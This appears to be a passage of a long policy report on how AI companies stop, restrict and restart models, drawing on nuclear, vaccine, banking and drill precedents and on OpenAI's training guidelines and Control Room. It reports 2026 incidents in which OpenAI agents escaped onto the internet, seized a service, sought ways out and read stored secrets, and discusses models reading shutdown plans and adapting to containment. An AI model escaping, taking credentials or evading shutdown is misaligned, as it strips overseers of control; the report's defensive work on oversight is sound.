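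Two events at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey showed why a plant needs both. On 25 February 1983, the automatic system signalled a trip, but the two circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stayed closed. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. The automatic system had also failed three days earlier, but an operator had tripped the reactor manually at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure and the plant restarted with a protection system that didn't work.

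The NRC then required every plant to have a written procedure for reviewing unplanned trips. The procedure must set out who conducts the review, what data they compare with the plant's expected behaviour, and what would make a restart acceptable. If staff can identify the cause and it is minor, they can usually restart the reactor without the NRC's permission. If they can't identify the cause, they should consult an independent group, such as the plant's own review committee, before restarting. If the reactor exceeded one of the safety limits in its licence, it must stay off until the NRC authorises a restart.

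Under this system, the decision to restart OpenAI's models on 7 July would probably have gone to the independent group. Responders knew how the agents had gained control of the service, but not why the models kept looking for ways out. An outsider who asked why might have learned about the message board, but only by questioning the staff who had already seen it.

Reactors are much better understood than AI models, and their operators practise on simulators and hold personal licences. An AI company can't simply copy the limits that trip a reactor, but it can copy the division of authority, which depends less on physics. Anyone at the controls can stop the reactor, but the decision to restart must come from more senior and more independent people when the event is more serious or harder to explain.

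### When stopping is dangerous

Switching a machine off doesn't necessarily make it safe. A reactor's fuel, for example, goes on producing heat after the chain reaction ends. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems and all three cores melted. Engineers who design a shutdown therefore have to plan for the state it leaves the plant in.

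Stopping an AI agent abruptly can leave systems in a dangerous state. If a company cuts off an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, the hospital may be worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. It might be safer to let the agent complete or reverse its current step while blocking new ones, but a company can't risk this if the agent itself is the danger.

The second and third premises fail when people depend on the model for something urgent. Resuming service does not undo the harm to a patient who missed a diagnosis during the outage. In the earlier example, a halt that cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 1 per cent. If the outage would also do $180 million of harm to hospitals and their patients, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

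Cyber defenders are a harder case, because they need the model most when a halt is most likely. A wave of attacks that use the model would set off the developer's alarms and also lead defenders to turn to the model for help. Attackers could even set off an alarm deliberately to take away the defenders' tools, so letting one anonymous report shut down a product that protects power companies would be a weakness.

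The closest precedent for stopping something that was saving lives is the American pause of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. On 13 April 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly recommended that vaccinators stop using it. They knew of six women, aged 18 to 48, who had developed both a rare blood clot in the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One of the women had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was less than one in a million.

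The agencies did not withdraw the vaccine's authorisation, but states and pharmacies followed their advice within hours. The agencies recommended the pause partly to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. The pause also gave doctors time to report cases they might otherwise have missed.

The CDC's outside advisory committee met the next day and declined to vote, because it wanted more data. By its second meeting, on 23 April, the CDC had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, and three deaths among about eight million recipients. CDC staff estimated what a million more doses would do:

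| Recipients | Covid-19 hospital admissions prevented | Covid-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |

The committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend the vaccine for all adults again. The FDA and CDC lifted the pause that evening and added a warning about clots. Government scientists had imposed the pause on limited evidence, and outsiders reviewed more evidence in public before the same agencies lifted it.

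The effect on public trust is less clear. In a poll later that April by KFF, a health research organisation, 46 per cent of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69 per cent for Pfizer's and 66 per cent for Moderna's. About a fifth of unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their mind about Covid-19 vaccination in some way. But the share of adults who had received a vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61 to 64 per cent. Daily vaccinations peaked around the time of the pause and then fell, but by then many of the most eager people had already had a dose. The pause seems to have damaged the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's reputation much more than confidence in vaccination generally.

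Regulators' later decisions suggest that the alarm was justified. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and in May it restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another one. The pause disrupted vaccination relatively little, because Pfizer and Moderna supplied more than 95 per cent of American doses. It was harder on homeless and housebound people, for whom a single injection was far more practical than two.

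Before deciding how easy a model should be to halt, an AI company should ask what its customers could use instead. No customers depend on a training run, so one engineer should be able to stop it. For a released product with a good substitute, on-call staff can reasonably have the power to limit or suspend it. If hospitals use a product that has no substitute, on-call staff could still block a dangerous feature, but a senior person should decide whether to withdraw the whole product, weighing the harm of the outage and working to a short deadline. The same person should decide when to restore it, since each hour of delay also carries risk.

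### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI proposed who should be able to stop a training run in the operational part of the safety-case guidelines it published on 28 September 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company announced its autumn training pause the same day. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the most detailed account of the approval process.

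Before a frontier RL run starts or continues, its team must write a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

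The dissent report is the best part of this design. It gives one person the job of disagreeing, so nobody has to volunteer, and it puts the objection in writing for the final decision-makers. In the Challenger case, the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. The report will be less useful if its author works for the same executive as the training team, or expects to join that team next year.

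Individual vetoes make approval harder. For example, if three reviewers judged independently, and each would catch 60 per cent of unsafe runs and wrongly block 10 per cent of safe ones, at least one would veto 94 per cent of unsafe runs and 27 per cent of safe ones. In practice, the reviewers read the same safety case and answer to the same chief executive, so they would make many of the same mistakes. Three vetoes would probably stop considerably fewer than 94 per cent of unsafe runs.

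*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes something similar for risky releases. Four groups would have to sign off, and each would have a "big red button" for emergencies. Its example is Challenger, where engineers could advise but had no veto. The example is a good one, but the engineers' company, Thiokol, did have something close to a veto, because a NASA manager said the night before the launch that he wouldn't launch over its objection. Thiokol's managers gave it up under pressure from NASA, their customer. A veto is much safer with the engineers who understand the danger than with executives who have to keep a client happy.

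Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This covers times when everyone is asleep, which the 30-minute rule for responders did not cover. But the run doesn't pause automatically if staff acknowledge the alert, so this safeguard would have made no difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders did acknowledge it.

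Other provisions apply after approval. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, the company should start a plan to pause every affected run. The training process should also let staff trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as data it generated or answers it graded for other models. This matters for restarts, because stopping one model doesn't remove its influence from another that learned from it. Senior leaders in charge of a run are to be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident response. This comes close to McKee's requirement that the decision-maker have something to lose.

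The board's Safety and Security Committee gets access to the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. This access is weaker than a veto, but the committee may have stronger powers elsewhere. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including halting a model's release. It is unclear whether this right extends to stopping a training run or refusing to let one restart. In August, OpenAI promised to write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The September veto settles this for planned reviews, but the published reports of the guidelines don't identify anyone who must approve a restart after an emergency stop.

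### Should executives have the last word?

Executives have some advantages. They understand the systems, can reassign hundreds of engineers in a day and know which customers an outage would hurt. They also answer for the result in court and in the press. They sometimes halt work at considerable cost, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. An outsider with a veto but no responsibility for the company could block safe work indefinitely, because they could be blamed for approving a run but not for blocking one.

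The main argument against leaving the decision to the company is that it bears the whole commercial cost of a halt but only part of the harm from continuing, because the victims are mostly other people and a bankrupt company can't compensate them. Suppose a halt would cost $20 million and prevent $2 billion of harm. Society would want the halt once the harm was more than 1 per cent likely. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would wait until it was 10 per cent likely, even if its executives were honest and well informed. All of the senior reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines work for the company, so their vetoes do little to correct this.

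An outside body could correct it if that body had its own access and the power to refuse, but without them it would depend on the company's goodwill. In a letter to OpenAI of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would station independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does with large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of placing staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Resident examiners would know the company's systems before an incident, and they could hear a warning like the one in May without waiting for executives to pass it on.

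Examiners need a standard to measure a company against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects auditors to approve dangerous models, because safety cases will rest on unprincipled judgements and the pressure to continue will be strong. The company would then carry on "with a stamp of approval". Westover also worries that a pause could last so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. He would prefer blunt limits, such as a six-month wait before a company can use a new model for AI research.

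These objections are strong against asking an outside body to certify that a model is safe, but weaker against giving it a narrower role in restarts. After OpenAI's September escape, an examiner could have checked whether engineers had closed the gap in the network and whether the automatic shutdown now worked, without any theory of the model's goals. An outside body would usually be too slow to order the first stop, but a restart leaves time for such checks. If the examiner could keep a training run off until it passed the checks, executives would no longer be the only people deciding when to end a halt that was losing their company money.

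## What must be in place before a decision can take effect within hours?

When an OpenAI agent escaped in September, most of the delay in stopping it came after a person had started investigating. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, so alerting someone sooner would have made almost no difference. OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the work (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A playbook therefore needs a time limit for every step, from the first alert until the last machine stops, so that the company can see which step is slow.

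### Reaching people at night

A playbook should start with a contact list. For each role, the list should give a name, a deputy, two ways to reach each of them, and the next person to call if neither answers. The roles should include the engineer who stops the model, the executive who can approve a withdrawal, a lawyer, whoever writes to customers, and the emergency desk of any cloud company that hosts the model.

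If each person has a 60 per cent chance of answering within five minutes, calling three people in turn reaches somebody 94 per cent of the time but can take 15 minutes. Paging all three at once gives the same chance within five minutes, but the playbook must specify who is in charge if several answer. The simplest rule is that the first person to acknowledge the page is in charge until they hand over.

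Legal rules also limit how quickly a board can act. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware's corporation law lets directors meet by phone. They can also act by e-mail without a meeting, but only if every director consents, so one director who can't be reached can block the decision. A director can't send a deputy to vote. Many companies' bylaws also require a day's notice of a special meeting, and a decision made without proper notice may be invalid if an absent director hasn't waived the notice.

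A board can solve most of these problems in advance. Delaware law allows it to create a committee, name other directors as alternates for absent members, and lower the committee's quorum to a third of its members. A committee of three could then act through any one director who can be reached. The board can also shorten the notice period for emergencies. Delaware has separate rules for emergency bylaws, but they cover catastrophes, such as wars and epidemics, that prevent a quorum from meeting. A dangerous model probably wouldn't qualify if the directors could still meet by phone.

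Responders also need a communication channel that the model can't read. 日本時事新聞 reports that once OpenAI moves a model from research to internal use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. If staff planned a shutdown on Slack, the model might be able to read the plan. The emergency channel should run on accounts outside the company's login system, and no AI tool should have access to it.

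A separate channel also helps when the company's own systems fail. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres from the internet for about six hours. The failure broke many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate outages, and the company had to send people to the data centres in person.

Callers should also prove who they are. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. A fraudster could use the same trick to order a halt or, worse, cancel one. Calling the person back on the number in the contact list takes a minute and defeats most such attempts.

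### A one-page briefing

An executive who has just woken up needs something they can read in two minutes. One named responder should write it, preferably not the engineer who is trying to fix the problem. It should fit on a page and contain:

- what staff saw, with times, kept apart from what they think it means
- how likely they think the danger is, and how good the evidence is
- two or three options, with the cost of each and how quickly staff could reverse it
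- what another hour's delay would cost
- any responder's objection, in their own words
- what will happen if nobody replies by the deadline

The likelihood should be a percentage, because words can hide large disagreements. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in their office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

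American intelligence agencies also require analysts to separate how likely something is from how confident they are in the evidence. A director who hears that a danger is 30 per cent likely should know whether that estimate is based on complete logs or on one odd request, because an estimate based on one request could change a lot in ten minutes.

Staff will probably be tempted to leave out the harm from delay because they have to guess at it. They can compare the harm they expect from one more hour of waiting with the hourly losses from each option. Even a poor guess is useful if it shows that waiting would do ten times as much harm as a temporary restriction. If OpenAI's responders had been required to write down on 27 June what they would lose by stopping the hacking test, they might have noticed how little it was.

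### Stopping, restricting and withdrawing a model

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI reports that the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to 凤凰网, monitoring software sends the suspect job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses the request. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the engine stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

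Because the check happens in the inference engine, researchers don't have to build a stop button into every program they write. This matters for large experiments, such as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Nobody could stop that many agents one by one. Agents reading OpenAI's stored secrets at the average rate of 19 July would read only one or two in 35 seconds.

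Control Room is also "fail-closed", meaning that if it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, frontier research models lose permission to produce output until it is working properly again. A model therefore can't avoid a halt by disabling the system that imposes it. But a software bug could also stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. That risk is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a public product the same design could turn a minor fault into an outage for every hospital that uses it. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system, where the company says it already has ways to take models down.

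The times known from 2026 look very different partly because they measure different things.

| Halt | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, 12 June | About 4 hours 40 minutes | From the government's letter to users losing access |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | From the alert to the first attempt to stop |
| OpenAI's escaped agent, 20 September | About 2 hours 30 minutes | From the monitoring alert to the stop |
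| Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | From the order to the end of the model's output; OpenAI's stated limit |

If Control Room had worked as described on 20 September, and the person who checked the alert had immediately ordered a stop, the agent would have run for less than 20 minutes. Detection and paging would have taken nearly all of that time. A board that hears a figure such as 35 seconds should ask when the timing starts and when staff last measured it with the system under full load.

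A company that improvises a shutdown can make the problem worse. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending the market millions of unwanted orders. The firm had no written procedure for responding to such a failure. Its staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then began sending unwanted orders too. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

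Released products need finer controls than research jobs, and the company has to collect the information for those controls before an incident. It can restrict customers in one country or industry only if it already knows which customers those are. Otherwise it may have to cut everyone off, as Anthropic did in June. To move customers to an older model, the company needs that model to be still running, with enough spare computing power. If the older model can handle only a tenth of normal traffic, the playbook should specify which customers get access.

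For each control, the playbook should list the date of the last test, how long it took, and the name of someone who can operate it, because a control with no recorded test can't be relied on to work.

### What a halt cannot reach

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not switch off those already on other people's computers. For an open model, the only decision that works like a halt is not to publish the weights. Once they are published, the developer can warn users, help fix the vulnerabilities the model can exploit, and withhold the next version.

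Copies hosted by partners are easier to stop, but the developer may need the partner's help. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer models or applications to users. It argues that each should have to secure the systems it controls. According to Amazon's documentation, for example, its Bedrock service runs other companies' models in accounts that those companies can't enter. To withdraw such a model within an hour, a developer would need Amazon's staff to act in that time. The developer should therefore agree on a deadline in the contract and test it, since a partner might reasonably want proof that the request is genuine before cutting off its own customers.

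Some of what an agent has started continues after the agent is halted. Control Room blocks a model's output, but a program that the agent has already started on another machine may keep running without it. Passwords the agent has copied still work, as do accounts it has created and keys it has left behind, like those that another OpenAI model used on 19 July.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an incident from continuing, from "threat neutralization", which removes the cause before anyone lifts the containment. If staff skip the second step, the incident can resume when they restore service. The same order of work suits the incidents of 2026, although they were far smaller than the catastrophes Gruetzemacher describes, which include a hostile system that leaves dormant copies of itself on scattered devices. After stopping the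 model, staff should cancel every credential it touched, search for programs and scheduled tasks it left running, and warn outside organisations whose systems it may have entered.

Gruetzemacher also recommends different preparations for accidents and for deliberate resistance by a model. An automatic circuit breaker works well for an accident, such as many agents competing for the same resources, because breaking the link between them stops the problem. A system that is trying to avoid control will adapt to the first measure, so staff need a planned series of stronger ones, such as isolating a network and then cutting off computing power. Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, so they should start with the automatic stop and check that the activity has ended before reporting that it has.

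### People who depend on the model

Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but they get none in an emergency withdrawal. The company should know in advance which customers use the model for urgent work, what they could use instead, and whom to contact at each customer at night. It should also ask them to test the substitute before an emergency happens.

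This preparation also affects the decision to halt. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the resulting harm will be manageable. He is writing about national emergencies such as power cuts, but the argument applies at least as well to a company. An executive who knows that every hospital customer has a working substitute has one less reason to wait for better evidence.

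Armed forces are a harder case because they may not want the developer to be able to halt a model at all. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and a week later his administration made Anthropic switch off two models.

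The memorandum addresses the real danger that a soldier could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation, whether because of a false alarm, a commercial dispute or an objection to the mission. But the same model might start to misbehave during an operation, and the developer's engineers would probably understand the fault better than anyone in the field. The memorandum requires controllability in military AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It therefore leaves room for stopping a model but would put the government in control of the stop.

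The memorandum forbids companies to have the ability to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" a system of this kind. It is unclear whether the approval condition also applies to disabling one. If it does, a company could keep the ability to stop the system, but only with official approval. If it applies only to modification, the company could not keep that ability at all. A supplier's lawyers should settle the question in the contract, because it will be hard to settle well in an emergency.

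A single emergency halt would probably not trigger the penalty. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern" of conduct contrary to the policy, and they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Even so, a company with a large military contract has a new reason to hesitate before halting a model, and its board should find out before any incident how much revenue is at stake.

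The proposed AI Kill Switch bill, by contrast, would require companies to always be able to switch off their models. A company could probably satisfy both the bill and the memorandum by giving the military a separate copy on government-controlled servers, with an officer able to shut it down. The company's halt would not stop that copy, so its playbook should include the officer's phone number, and the contract should require the government to listen if the company reports a dangerous fault. The memorandum also calls for agencies to use advanced models from several suppliers, which would make the loss of any one of them less disruptive.

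### What banks' living wills suggest

Banks offer the closest precedent for planning to stop something that many people depend on. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the US Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, showing how they could fail without bringing down others. Each plan identifies the services that must continue, such as payments. It also identifies the staff and suppliers those services rely on, and who might take over each part. Regulators can reject a plan, and in April 2016 they judged the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, not credible.

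These plans had mixed results in the bank failures of 2023. In December 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had filed one with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed American banks. On Thursday 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to take another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on Friday morning without a buyer ready. The government had to guarantee all its deposits that weekend, and the FDIC took 16 days to sell most of the business. First Republic Bank weakened over about seven weeks, so the FDIC had time to find bidders and sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase on the day it closed.

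A written plan evidently did not make up for the missing time. Silicon Valley Bank had also neglected simple preparations. The Federal Reserve's review found that in 2022 the bank did not test whether it could borrow from the central bank's lending facility, and that it lacked the arrangements to move collateral there quickly. An AI company with a shutdown procedure that nobody has run is in a similar position. In 2024 the FDIC tightened its rules to make large banks show that they can quickly give potential buyers the information they need.

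Credit Suisse had a more complete plan, but the Swiss authorities chose not to use it. Instead, on 19 March 2023, they arranged for UBS to take over the bank. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, concluded later that year that the authorities could have carried out the plan. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that doing so would probably have caused an international financial crisis. She may have been right, but officials had still spent years preparing a plan that they didn't trust when they needed it.

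An AI company's version should be much shorter than a bank's, because a halt is usually temporary and staff may have to carry it out in an hour. The company should have its directors read it while they are calm and ask them directly whether they would use it. If they would not, perhaps because withdrawing the model would hurt too many customers, the company needs a less drastic option that they would choose.

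### How ready are the companies?

Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating loss-of-control incidents. They also warned that firewalls and other ordinary security tools might not be enough to contain an AI system, and that containment could fail if the system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended clear escalation procedures and fast, flexible containment measures. Guidelight reviewed published containment plans in August 2026 and found them thin.

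OpenAI now has a central list of jobs on its research systems and a stated stopping time. The list should also help with restarts, which OpenAI had to decide job by job after the July break-in. Much less is public about how quickly any company could restrict or withdraw a popular product, especially one that partners host. Some companies may be better prepared than they appear, since they may keep detailed plans private to avoid helping attackers. A board or regulator can ask to see the test results in private.

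### A playbook for an invented company

Larkfield is a fictional company with one released model. It has 3,000 business customers, including 12 hospitals, and a cloud partner hosts a second copy of the model. This page of its playbook applies when an agent uses a password or key that nobody gave it.

| Time after alert | Who acts | What they do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Monitoring software | Saves the logs and pages the on-call engineer and deputy | The head of security gets a page after 5 minutes |
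| 5 minutes | On-call engineer | Blocks agents in the affected accounts (last test: 3 minutes) | Software blocks them at 10 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Incident lead | Sends the briefing through the separate emergency channel | The deputy sends it |
| 30 minutes | Duty executive | Continues, restricts or withdraws | Agent features go off for everyone except the hospitals |
| 45 minutes | Customer lead | Calls the hospitals and, if necessary, moves them to the previous model (last test: 11 minutes) | The duty executive calls |
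| 60 minutes | Cloud partner | Applies the same restriction to its copy (last test: 52 minutes) | The duty executive calls the partner's security chief |
| 2 hours | Security team | Cancels the credentials, looks for programs left running and warns outsiders | The restriction stays |
| 4 hours | Board committee; any one of three directors | Reviews the halt and sets the next deadline | The restriction stays for 24 hours |

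The alert arrives at 3:05 a.m. At 3:20 the incident lead sends this briefing:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What staff saw | At 2:52 agents in two accounts used an administrator password that neither customer had given them. Larkfield has blocked both accounts. |
| Likelihood | 20 per cent that the same fault affects other customers. The evidence is weak, because staff have read the logs of only one account. |
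| Cost of delay | If the fault is widespread, about $3 million of harm an hour, so $600,000 an hour on average |
| Option 1 | Turn off agent features for everyone except the hospitals: $50,000 an hour, reversible in 3 minutes, and should stop nearly all of the harm |
| Option 2 | Withdraw the model: $400,000 an hour, and the hospitals must switch to the previous version |
| Objection | One engineer thinks a customer's employee shared the password by mistake. |
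| If nobody replies by 3:35 | Option 1 takes effect. |

On these figures, the executive should turn off agent features without waiting to find out whether the engineer is right. Withdrawing the model would cost another $350,000 an hour and, as far as anyone knows at 3:20, would prevent little further harm. The staff should read the hospitals' logs first, because the agents there are still running.

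The test times also show a flaw in the playbook. The cloud partner needs 52 minutes to restrict its copy of the model, so if Larkfield calls only after the executive decides at 3:35, that copy will run unrestricted until 4:27, well past the 60-minute deadline. Larkfield should warn the partner as soon as the engineer blocks the first account, even though some of these warnings will turn out to be unnecessary.

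## Do rehearsals work, and how should an oversight body run one?

Larkfield's playbook depends on an executive answering the phone at 3:30 a.m. and a cloud partner acting when asked. The company can't know whether either will happen until it tries. Rehearsals are good at finding faults like these, and participants usually come away better informed and more confident. The evidence that they then perform better in a real emergency is much weaker.

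### Discussions, call-outs and live drills

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would make the decisions talk through an invented emergency. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes tabletops as fairly easy to organise and particularly useful for introducing a new plan. The pressure is usually low, and organisers often compress time so a group can cover several days in a morning. A tabletop can show that two executives each believe the other has authority to withdraw a model. It reveals little about how long each step would take, because participants only describe what they would do.

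An unannounced call-out test measures whether people respond when they aren't expecting it. In the simplest kind, the organiser pages everyone on the contact list one evening and times the replies. New York City's health department ran a more ambitious test in 2015 and 2016, sending actors who pretended to have symptoms of measles or the virus MERS into emergency departments. In 95 visits, staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them 78 per cent of the time. A discussion exercise would probably have missed the failures in the other 22 per cent, since most hospital staff know how they should handle an infectious patient.

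In a live technical drill, staff operate the real controls. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) explains that staff who only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard, or to turn on the water in a decontamination tent, may discover in a real emergency that they don't know how.

| Rehearsal | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
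| Tabletop exercise | Gaps in authority, disagreements about priorities, missing information | Slow systems, wrong phone numbers, controls that don't work |
| Unannounced call-out | Who answers, how quickly, and whether deputies know their role | Whether those people would decide well |
| Live technical drill | Whether the stop works, how long it takes and what else it breaks | Whether anyone would have ordered it |

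Live drills can also help with emergencies that nobody rehearsed. Facebook used to disconnect parts of its own infrastructure deliberately in drills it called "storms". It had never simulated losing the network that links its data centres, which caused the 2021 outage. But the company said the earlier drills had taught engineers how to bring services back gradually without overloading them.

Staff can mistake an unannounced test for a real emergency. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency ran a missile drill without warning its staff. The recorded message included the word "exercise" several times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One employee believed the attack was real and sent an alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no message ready. An AI company should label every message in an exercise as part of the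 exercise, prevent participants from using its real customer-alert system, and have a cancellation notice ready.

### Better confidence or better performance?

Most of the research concerns hospitals and public health agencies. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. After an exercise, participants knew more about plans and procedures and felt more competent, and organisations commonly found gaps in their plans. It was unclear whether the improvements lasted or led to a better response in real emergencies.

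Later reviews have not settled the question. Ledbury and colleagues found 22 suitable studies of mass-casualty exercises, none of them a randomised trial. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six of the 15 gave enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

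Major emergencies are rare and unpredictable, so researchers can seldom compare people who rehearsed with people who didn't, but they had a chance to in Manchester. In March 2017 the city's health services held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and a live one called Socrates, in which hospitals practised receiving 187 simulated casualties from an attack. Two months later, on 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena.

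Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 among the rest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups rated the effectiveness of their own response almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94. They also rated their organisations' command and coordination nearly the same.

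The researchers nonetheless call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That goes too far, because all their data came from respondents' own accounts, and people who valued the exercises may have been more willing to reply. But the survey could also have missed a real benefit, because staff who had skipped the exercises worked alongside colleagues who had taken part, and some said they were glad of the help.

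The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular decisions. Exercise Socrates had tested a new plan that assigned each hospital a set number of casualties. The ambulance service used that plan on the night, so controllers didn't have to phone hospitals to ask for beds. One interviewee said they had kept operating theatre space free for head injuries because of something they learned in the exercise.

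Twenty-four of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This suggests a live exercise is more useful than a discussion, but the numbers are small and eight people attended both. Elsa was also mainly for commanders, whose jobs on the night were different. A cheaper simulation may be enough for some purposes. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* that simple simulations can give many of the same learning benefits as full-scale drills, with similar time pressure.

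The evidence for debriefing afterwards is stronger. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples covering 2,136 teams and individuals. Debriefing improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. They describe this as an improvement of about 25 per cent, or 21 per cent without those results. These percentages are changes in rank, not in speed or number of mistakes. An average team that debriefed would do better than about 75 per cent of teams that didn't, instead of 50 per cent.

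Reviews of a rehearsal should also separate impressions from results. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's figures, studies that used ratings found that debriefing had an effect of 1.07 standard deviations, while those with objective measures, such as simulator scores, found 0.58. The smaller figure is still a large benefit for a session that lasted 18 minutes on average. But many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefing at random, only two were unpublished, and 40 of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks. Nobody has run a comparable test on boards deciding whether to halt an AI model.

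### How quickly do people forget?

Arthur and colleagues published the standard review of skill decay in 1998, covering 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss within a day of training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss that large would take an average performer down to about the 8th percentile of newly trained people. The estimate rests on very little evidence, since only 2 per cent of the data covered gaps longer than a year and half covered a week or less.

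Tatel gathered far more data, from 457 sources. He estimates that accuracy falls by about 0.7 standard deviations after six months and 1.2 after a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, reports that people who don't use a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

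The results behind these averages varied widely, and the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the differences between studies of accuracy. Tatel also limited his analysis to skills that involve physical movement, such as medical procedures, so his results are a better guide to how often an engineer should practise operating a shutdown than to how often directors should practise weighing evidence. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* covers workplace training more broadly. It found a smaller average loss, of 0.38 standard deviations, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time since training.

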